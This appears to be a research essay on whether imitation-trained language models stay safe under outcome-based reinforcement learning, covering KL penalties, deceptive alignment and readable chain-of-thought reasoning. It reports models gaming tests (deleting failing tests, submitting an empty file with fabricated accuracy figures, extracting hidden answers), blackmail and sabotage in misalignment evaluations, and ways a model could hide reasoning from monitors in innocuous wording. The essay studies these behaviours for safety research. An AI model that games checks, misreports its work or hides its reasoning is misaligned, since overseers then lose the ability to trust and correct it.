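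Chess models have outplayed the people in their data, so imitation has no strict human ceiling on output. The gains from imitation alone were modest, though, so it may still be true that imitators won't far exceed people. Even that limit wouldn't rule out a catastrophe. If 10,000 copies of a human-level model each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do about 274 years of one person's work in a day. Together they could do something no person could, even if every copy stayed within the ceiling.

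A system that is safe because it is weak stays safe only until developers make it stronger. Brandes admits to perhaps having overestimated how much commercial effort would go into building better systems around unchanged models. Reinforcement learning makes the model itself stronger, and rewarding correct answers doesn't limit it to human-level performance. The premise that models can't do what no person can is already false in programming contests.

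### Indistinguishability

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) base their argument on how well an advanced AI would imitate people, not on its weakness. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, it probably won't do this.

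This argument gets stronger as the predictor improves, so it doesn't need a ceiling on prediction. It can also hold when the model is better than people at some things, since a model that plays chess somewhat better than the people it learned from is no more likely to resemble a tyrant.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a related result for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can consult a demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the result puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also needs to consult the demonstrator less and less often. An ordinary language model has no demonstrator to consult, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

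Ordinary training gives much weaker assurance. Suppose that at every token, a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to something no person would write there. This raises its average loss by only about 0.000001, but the model would still write about a million such tokens in every trillion. Scattered tokens like these wouldn't produce a takeover, which would take many consistent steps. The danger would have to come from something inside the model that persistently steers its output, and most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe something like this.

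A more basic problem with their premise about history is that no one has ever controlled all of humanity because no one has been able to. Plenty of people have wanted more power than they could get, so history is poor evidence about what an imitator would do if it had the ability. One could reply that a good imitator wouldn't have the ability either, but that reply depends on the first argument's ceiling on output.

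The argument is more convincing about extinction than about seizing power, because its premise about extinction concerns motives. Hardly anyone wants everybody, including their own family, to die. A faithful imitator with enormous power might become a tyrant, but it probably wouldn't choose extinction.

### Planning inside the imitator

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system that can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must contain the ability to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter call this the rational subroutine argument. In their version, the model's planning component finds that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then gains that control. The tweet they cite contains only the first step, so they may be answering a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made there.

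One of their two answers is that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily, which is nothing like searching for the best possible use of every resource in reach. A model needs only this human kind of planning to predict people.

The other answer is that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. A planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose its goal is to manufacture computers, and its actions are keystrokes that can send emails and access a bank account. It can output the right keystrokes, but nothing happens until someone or something types them. Inside a predictor, the plan is an intermediate result that helps to predict what a person would write. The plan would take effect directly only if the available actions were to write values into the memory locations that hold the planner's output. Imitating a person's planning never requires the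 model to solve a planning problem with those actions.

The first answer is right about most human text. But the training data may also include games by Stockfish, and predicting those well takes superhuman planning, though only in chess. The second answer works for a predictor whose text people only read. If a developer connects the model to an email account, the software will send whatever emails the model writes. Even then, any plan in those emails would be one that the imitated person might have made.

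Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes this protection. The model's actions are the tokens it produces, and training rewards whichever outputs reach the goal when a program carries them out. This is true whether the model can barely program or wins programming contests.

Such a model won't necessarily try to control humanity. Cohen and Hutter's warning applies only to agents that plan over the long term and are trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible." A model rewarded for answering single mathematics questions fits the training condition better than the planning condition. The warning applies more fully as developers train models on longer tasks.

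### Whether perfect planning is simpler than human planning

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes another way that imitation might produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should learn a good approximation of a person's planning process, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the learner might leave out the limit. The resulting planner could have reasons that the person lacked for gathering resources and power. Krueger was quite uncertain about how much this matters, and acknowledged that mistakes in imitating people might be fairly harmless.

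Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They reply that a learner has to fit all of its data, and no one in the data has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from a planner that would take over the world to perfect it. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would also be more complicated than one that always acted like a person.

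This is a good reply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the perfect planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human, and the learner halves an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit. The perfect planner is then initially 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the human explanation. If each recorded decision is twice as likely under the human explanation, the two are equally probable after 100 decisions. After 1,000, the human explanation is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable.

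But this works only where the two explanations predict different behavior. Someone with ordinary abilities who secretly wanted unlimited power would mostly go to work and pay the rent, because an attempt to seize control would fail. A learner trained on records of ordinary people can therefore rule out superhuman planning much faster than it can rule out unlimited ambition. People also write a lot about what they want, which gives the learner more evidence about their ambitions, though not about what they would want with far more power.

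A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns how people limit their plans. This would matter if someone deployed a copy saved in between. Such an early copy would probably plan poorly, but nobody can be sure which a large network learns first.

### Whether imitation continues after training

A model could also imitate people during training and stop afterwards. In deceptive alignment, a part of the network with its own goal helps the model imitate well so that training will leave that part unchanged, then pursues its goal once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, this part would only approve the work of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

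They also argue that a part of a predictor doesn't need to account for anything that happens after the current computation ends. This argument is much less convincing for a model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, because such a model will earn more reward if it can predict the later effects of its actions.

Another of Cohen and Hutter's replies does rely on a ceiling on output. An imitator might continue a story in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world. They argue that the story wouldn't contain a plan that works in reality, because human authors can't produce one. This is a good reply if the model knows only what one author knows, but a model that combines the knowledge of thousands of people might produce a plan that works.

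Apart from that case, their argument mainly needs human behavior to be the target of training. In the comments on *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), a post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, Abram Demski calls human imitation a relatively safe target, which makes the industry's move away from it worrying. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a KL penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem. Avoiding rewards isn't enough either, because a model trained only to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought is imitating something that was not itself trained to act like a person.

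### Inherited motives

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why he thinks the niceness of earlier language models was mostly real. A pretrained model writes what people write, whether or not it has goals. When people on the Internet are nice, they usually aren't waiting for a chance to betray someone, so a model that copies them will usually stay nice when circumstances change.

Byrnes contrasts this with a person who has no social instincts. When such a person sees Ahmed waiting in line for ice cream, they learn that waiting in line is a way to get ice cream, but they feel no wish to behave as Ahmed does. He expects an AI that gets its abilities from rewards to treat human behavior the same way, as information it can use.

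He divides a model's behavior into lasting niceness, feigned niceness, and everything else. Suppose the shares after pretraining are 45%, 5% and 50%. Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers, which removes the third kind but can't separate the first two while they look the same. Their shares become 90% and 10%, so lasting niceness is still nine times as common as feigned niceness.

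Rewards for success can change that ratio. Suppose the front succeeds 20% more often because it will cheat when cheating works, and each round of training multiplies each share by its success rate, then rescales both. After ten rounds, lasting niceness goes from nine times as common as the front to only about 1.5 times. If cheating never helped, the ratio would stay at nine. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on whether bad behavior pays off during training, and that a small advantage compounds over repeated rounds.

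Reward hacking, which means obtaining reward in a way the designers didn't intend, doesn't require a capable model. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests. It fixes the program properly 10% of the time and deletes the failing test 1% of the time, and the checker rewards both. Under the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty, the two keep their relative frequencies, so the trained model deletes the test in 1 of every 11 rewarded attempts. If the program is so hard that the model fixes it only 0.1% of the time but still deletes the test 1% of the time, the share rises to 10 of every 11. In this example, reward hacking is more common where the model is weaker.

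The best objection to the first half of Byrnes's argument is that copying behavior may not copy the motives behind it. Yudkowsky's actress can play a kind person without being kind. Byrnes thinks imitation also copies human-like desires because they underlie the behavior. Kulveit's point about limited resources lends this some support, since the most efficient way to predict a kind person in many different situations may be to reproduce some of what makes them kind. But this is a guess about what happens inside the network, and Byrnes himself gives cases where models have not generalized as people would, such as the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

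One objection to the second half is that developers can fix training tasks that reward cheating. Byrnes agrees that some tasks had bugs that let models succeed by lying, and he expects developers to make models more competent while losing less niceness. He doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely. He based his claim that training for success favors the front partly on general reasoning and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more. Those reports alone can't show that the models' niceness is a front, since a model may cheat on a test without any wider plan.

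### Readable reasoning

Andresen says in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that models became easier to monitor almost by accident. Developers wanted models to think for longer, and that meant having them write down steps that people could read.

The safety argument starts from the fact that a transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive operations for each token. Planning to deceive people probably takes many steps, because the planner has to consider what they would notice and how they would react. A model would therefore have to write down much of the plan. A base model writes as people do, and people rarely write their reasoning in a code that careful readers can't decipher. To hide its plan, the model would have to work out why and how to hide it without writing that down either. So models might become able to do useful research through a chain of thought before they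 can plan a deception without writing the plan down.

This argument needs neither kind of human ceiling. It needs a limit on what the model can work out without writing, and that limit comes from the number of layers, not from human ability. But nobody knows how many steps a dangerous deception would take, and the cups puzzle showed that a network can do a lot in parallel.

Even a base model's written reasoning may be misleading. Most published text leaves out the reasoning behind its conclusions, so training favors a model that can reach conclusions without writing out the steps. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and an imitator will copy this habit. *o1 is a bad idea* therefore claims only that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning is "in some sense" how it reaches an answer. Demski argues that the written steps probably help because of what they mean, since nobody trained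 the model to prompt itself in clever ways.

Outcome-based training rewards clever self-prompting. It strengthens anything in the chain of thought that leads to better answers, even if the words help for reasons other than their meaning. Demski thinks a model could in principle develop a new internal language. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* adds that requiring the steps to look logical may not help, because a model could hide extra information in logical-looking text.

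Such a code could start by chance. Suppose a model is unsure which of two numbers is the right answer, and a calculation it doesn't write out makes it slightly more likely to begin a sentence with "So" when the smaller one is correct. If its later tokens also depend on this cue, the model will be right a little more often. Training on the successful attempts then strengthens the link, and the word carries information that no reader would notice. A code that could hide a whole plan would have to be far more elaborate, but the pressure to develop one would be stronger if developers rewarded short answers, which leave less room for open reasoning. A later base model could also learn the code from text on the web, without being rewarded for using it.

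One commenter on Demski's post thought that models trained to reason out loud might actually be safer than the alternative, provided their chains of thought remain faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reaches its answers. The commenter considered this possible but not something that would happen by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that it depends on the alternative, and ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

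1. A pretrained model with a little training on human feedback, inside software that organizes many calls to it.
2. A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful. One such measure is to have another program paraphrase the steps, which should preserve their meaning but disrupt a code that depends on the exact wording.
3. The same kind of model without those measures, so that its chain of thought turns into a specialized jargon.
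4. A model that passes its internal states forward directly and doesn't need to write its reasoning as text.

Kokotajlo expects the order to be reversed for capability and predicts that companies will move down the list. According to the forum post *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, the fourth design is attractive because readable text is surely not the most efficient way to express thoughts.

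The two views are compatible. A faithful reasoning model would be safer than one that thinks without text, but it might still be less safe than a base model with good software around it. Kokotajlo adds that faithful reasoning lets developers see when training has failed to give a model good values, and then try again, though it doesn't instill those values itself. He hopes that enough research could keep companies using faithful reasoning models for some time, possibly until they reach AGI.

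Other commenters disagreed about how far the language would drift. One thought a model might invent a better language for mathematics, but expected that people would still understand it. Another compared such a language to Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. That proof looks like mathematical English but is very hard to follow, so text can stay close to English and still be of little use to a person checking it.

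Outcome-based training affects a different premise in each argument:

| Argument | Human ceiling it needs | Premise that outcome-based training affects |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | On output | The model can't do what no person can |
| Indistinguishability | Neither | Training aims at human behavior |
| Inherited motives | Neither | The model's conduct comes from people, and training doesn't favor decency that is only a front |
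| Readable reasoning | Neither, but it needs a limit on unwritten reasoning | The written steps mean what they seem to mean |

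## Does staying close to the base model preserve the safety of imitation?

With current methods, staying close to the base model probably doesn't preserve the safety of imitation. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a base model that predicts what people would do, but the base model also gives some probability to things people would never do. In theory, and in one small experiment, a model can learn such behavior through reinforcement learning while incurring only a small penalty. Several published recipes for reasoning models also weaken the penalty or leave it out. A model trained without the penalty can still end up fairly close to the base model, but even a model that stays close can hack its reward.

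### The hope

Two of the safety arguments about imitation depend on training the model to act as a person would, and outcome rewards train it to do something else. A KL penalty might partly restore this, because it penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. If the base model writes what people would write, the trained model should then do little that a person wouldn't.

The KL penalty suits this purpose because it penalizes behavior that the base model is unlikely to produce. If the base model does something with probability p, a model that always does it has a KL divergence from the base model of at least log(1/p), measured in nats. That minimum is 13.8 nats for behavior with a probability of one in a million, and it is infinite for behavior with a probability of zero.

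Some other measures of distance don't provide this protection. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 1%, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the base model would never take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under this kind of limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely.

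### Why a predictor of people differs from people

Suppose people never send a certain kind of message, but the base model sends it one time in 1,000. Pretraining does little to remove such a rare error. If the model still sends the message at the same rate after reinforcement learning, its KL divergence from the base model can be zero, while its KL divergence from people is infinite.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor must assign some probability to odd behavior because it doesn't have enough evidence to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs many hypotheses about how people act and gives shorter ones more initial weight.

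If a hypothesis H describes people well, a second hypothesis H′ can agree with it until some event happens for the first time, then predict that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can favor H. If H′ takes 100 more bits to describe, its weight stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of H. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger doesn't help here, because it relied on recorded decisions that the competing explanations predicted differently.

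Once the event happens, a trained model can switch to seeking reward by adding about 100 bits, or 69 nats, to its divergence from the predictor. Continued reward-seeking is evidence for H′, so the predictor gives more and more probability to further reward-seeking. The total divergence is therefore about the same for ten steps as for a million.

### The theorem

Let U be the utility function, such as the sum of all rewards, and let V\* be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve. Let ξ be the Bayesian predictor, x the history so far, and K(z) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes z. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a constant d such that, for every U, every event E that has just happened for the first time, and every v below V\*, some policy π has an expected utility above v and

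KL(π, ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(x))] / log 2.

The divergence covers every remaining step, in the worst case over what the agent might observe. (The proof gives a tighter bound, with the bracket multiplied by log 2, which matches the conversion from 100 bits to 69 nats.)

The right-hand side can be small. A program that adds up rewards is short, and d covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. The last term can be small too, even though it involves the whole history, because v is adjustable. Even if the history contains a billion bits of information, roughly 50 bits are enough to specify a product that puts v within 1% of V\*.

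The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, the remaining new events take more bits to describe, but the number grows very slowly. Step number 2⁴⁰, for example, happens only once and takes few bits to describe. The agent can imitate the predictor without penalty until such an event, then switch to different behavior.

The theorem assumes that the predictor is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run exactly. It also shows only that some policy can get near-maximal reward while diverging little from the base model. That is dangerous if the agent can find such a policy and if near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as taking control of the reward away from people. A penalty strict enough to keep the divergence below the theorem's bound could still prevent this.

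### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, one copy of the base model played a student, and the agent, which started from the same base model, played the teacher. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

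The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty for each token, but they couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. So they instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it couldn't make every reply empty, but it used most of its budget trying.

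Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start, as the theory predicts. Suppose the base model leaves the teacher's first turn empty 1% of the time, the second 10%, the third 50%, and each later turn 99%. A model that leaves 100 turns in a row empty then diverges from it by about 8.6 nats. If every turn had a 1% chance of being empty regardless of what came before, the divergence would be 460 nats. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, silence was about as common with a limit of 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the divergence per token had halved.

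In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the base model's conversations beat the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and the 20-nat agent's 88.7%. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the base model.

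The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small one-time penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking itself is simple enough to keep the penalty small, because silence is simple whatever the reward. The reward was also poor, though a penalty is supposed to help in that situation.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which queries a human demonstrator when it is uncertain. The imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all others at least as probable. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it, and queries the demonstrator with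 the remaining probability.

Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 40% and 60%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 40%, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If one model predicts reward-seeking after a new event and another gives it zero probability, the imitator never seeks reward on its own.

As long as the set of models contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. An ordinary predictor doesn't provide this guarantee.

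Cohen and colleagues prove that the set always contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. They also bound how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Their main safety result concerns a bad event that would have probability p over t steps with the demonstrator in charge. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the set always contains the true model is at most

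t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁹, s is about 5 × 10³⁴. Even for a single step, the bound then falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−360 billion). The result is therefore useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

In a toy example, the imitator did much better than these bounds require. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

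That example had a small, known set of models that included the true one. For real people, nobody can list all the plausible models, and the true one may not be among them. The method also takes far too much computation to run exactly, and nobody has found a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained networks might serve as the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility.

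Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose another way to make a Bayesian agent cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. Suppose it usually earns 0.9 and believes a new strategy has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −100. The new strategy's expected reward is −0.01, so the agent keeps its current one.

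### Whether reward or normal behavior extends further

In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one commenter doubted that new situations are a special problem for imitation, because an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to future ones can probably also extrapolate from past normal behavior to normal behavior now. Another replied that reward extends further than normal behavior does. People would reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would have thought of, so an agent could pursue normal goals in many abnormal ways.

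The theorem supports the reply, because a rule for adding up rewards applies unchanged after any event, while the predictor has to estimate what people would do. But a reward can be easy to extend to new situations and still be wrong in them, as the teacher's reward was for conversations in which nobody spoke.

Another objection was that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Developers would then need a more direct definition of good and bad outcomes. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. A budget leaves some room for improvement, because making a model reliably do what people manage once in 100,000 attempts takes only 11.5 nats. The same budget would also allow a model to reliably produce bad behavior that is equally rare in people.

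In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the original poster suggested that training which limits changes in behavior makes extreme, unexpected solutions less likely. A commenter replied that the KL penalty acts mostly on individual sentences, so a model could write long, natural paragraphs that end by endorsing blatant reward hacking. This fits the experiment, in which each empty turn was likely given the ones before it, but the conversation as a whole was bizarre.

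### What developers do now

Cohen and colleagues write that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base model. This claim is too strong, at least for reasoning models whose training recipes are published.

The penalty is still common in training on human preferences, where a second network learns to predict people's ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model may exploit that network's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text the ratings network was trained on. The reference model in this setting has usually learned to imitate written demonstrations, so it isn't a pure predictor of people's text.

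*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, included a penalty for diverging from a reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* kept such a penalty, but it was so weak that the reward for a correct answer could offset up to 1,000 nats of divergence, 50 times the larger budget in the teacher experiment. DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference model, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original base model.

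*DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty on the grounds that it isn't needed when a model learning long chains of thought can move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025) also dropped it, and *DeepTool* (2026) set its weight, β, to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

A recipe that includes a penalty may not use it to preserve human behavior. In small experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalized distance from the recent version of the model that had written the attempts. This penalty kept GRPO training from collapsing when rewards were rare, but it could not keep the model close to any imitator of people. Companies' unpublished recipes may differ.

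### How far a model moves without a penalty

When β is zero, the training objective does not refer to the base model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The model being trained still starts as the base model and learns from its own attempts, which may be enough to keep it close to the base model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation of examples with reinforcement learning that had no penalty for moving away from the base model. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robotics model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning had hardly affected the models' other abilities, while imitation had damaged them substantially. Reinforcement learning also moved the models much less from where they started, as measured by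 KL divergence on the new task.

This seems to happen because the model learns from its own attempts. On the science questions, training the model to imitate its own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO. Adding wrong answers from another model to ordinary imitation didn't help. In a toy task, imitating examples chosen to be as close as possible to the original model preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did.

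Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. This is the limiting case of Korbak and colleagues' formula. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the resulting policy is log(1/p) nats away from it, or 3.9 nats for a success rate of 2%.

These results don't contradict *DAPO*, because even the closest successful policy may be far from the base model if success takes thousands of tokens of unfamiliar reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues used fairly small models and say it is unknown whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. They also measured lost abilities, not safety.

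Staying close to the base model doesn't rule out reward hacking. If the model that deletes a failing test 1% of the time never fixes the program, the closest policy that always earns the reward deletes the test every time. That policy is 4.6 nats from the starting model, less than half of the smaller budget in the teacher experiment.

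## What has happened to behaviour as outcome training has grown?

Reinforcement learning can make a model cheat far more often when cheating earns a reward. Experiments that train copies of the same model in different ways show this fairly clearly. The effect on written reasoning is less certain. One controlled comparison found that the reasoning became harder to follow, while other studies found that it became a better guide to how the model reached its answer, at least for a while. The most serious incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, had so many possible causes that nobody can yet say how much reinforcement learning contributed.

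### Cheating on tests

The research nonprofit METR rates AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
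| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

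We can't tell from this test why Sol cheats so much. Sol may differ from earlier models in size and training tasks as well as in the amount of reinforcement learning, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions also matters.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gets closer to the cause by comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly to imitate written answers. Thaman gave both models tools for running code and editing files, then set them tasks such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. V3 exploited a loophole 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that the program never opened the file containing the finished model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

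Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. V3's training as an assistant, which R1-Zero did not have, could have discouraged cheating. Testing the base model would help separate the two effects. Thaman calls the comparison observational, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it suggestive. The exact rates may also be unreliable. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on one group of tasks, which requires at least 250 observations, but describes only 10 instances of six steps each for that group, plus 35 chains of tasks across all the groups.

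*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner experiment. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. Training rewarded it for passing the test, while the researchers separately checked the arithmetic. Of the eight models they trained, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual task, even though they could have cheated throughout training.

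The researchers then trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The filter on these solutions checked only whether the test had passed, so it let the cheating ones through. After this imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate of two of the larger models to over 96%, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

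This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally. It also shows a risk in distillation, since the bad examples came from a reasoning model. One student copied its teacher's way of cheating, which was nearly always to disable the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

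*DeepSeek-R1* also reports reward hacking of a network that rated how helpful answers were, which can make a model worse at complex reasoning.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also behaved badly outside those tasks. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

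In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. As in Anthropic's study, the instructions included hints about the loopholes. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

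The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, with higher numbers meaning worse behaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to expand its own role. The runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 and had become clearly more misaligned during training. Runs with the loopholes closed showed no such increase.

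Because every run began with the same model and problems, differences in scale, tools or autonomy can't explain the result. But the closed version may be a weak control. If it kept the incorrect tests, almost nothing could earn a reward, and the model would have learned very little. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training rewards cheating, but it isn't good evidence about outcome training on sound tasks.

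Inoculation prompting was the most effective remedy in both studies. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model learns from human text that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthens those other traits. When cheating is allowed, it isn't a sign of bad character, so rewarding it wouldn't have the same effect. If this is right, cheating leads to other misbehaviour partly because the model imitates people.

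Inoculation prompting may not be reliable, though. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which it had no measurable benefit. They also tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than untreated models, so its stated views were a poor guide to how further training would change it.

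### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on supervising models by reading their reasoning, warned that more outcome training might stop rewarding text that people can read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested this with three small base models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They trained some copies to imitate written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and others by reinforcement learning. To measure readability, they had three other models guess the final answer from part of the working, without seeing the problem.

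Sullivan and Koller found that the written reasoning of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between copies with similar accuracy. For Alibaba's Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that reasoning becomes harder to follow when a model has to learn something new. With only three models, other differences between them could explain the pattern equally well.

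This is the best-controlled comparison of readability, because each pair of copies shares a base model. However, the gap doesn't prove that reinforcement learning made the working less clear. The written solutions were tidy, so imitating them may have made the working clearer than the base model's.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that developers of the most advanced models can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem doesn't support this suggestion, because they measure drift as KL divergence from human text, which increases whenever a model stops making mistakes that people make. In the earlier multiplication example, people are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has drifted by 0.43 nats, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has drifted by 2.26 nats. The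 drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, but the answers remain readable.

There is better evidence of a drawback in practice. Sullivan and Koller note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that discouraging this made the text more readable but reduced performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that looked like nonsense. Removing those passages made the models much less accurate, so they apparently helped.

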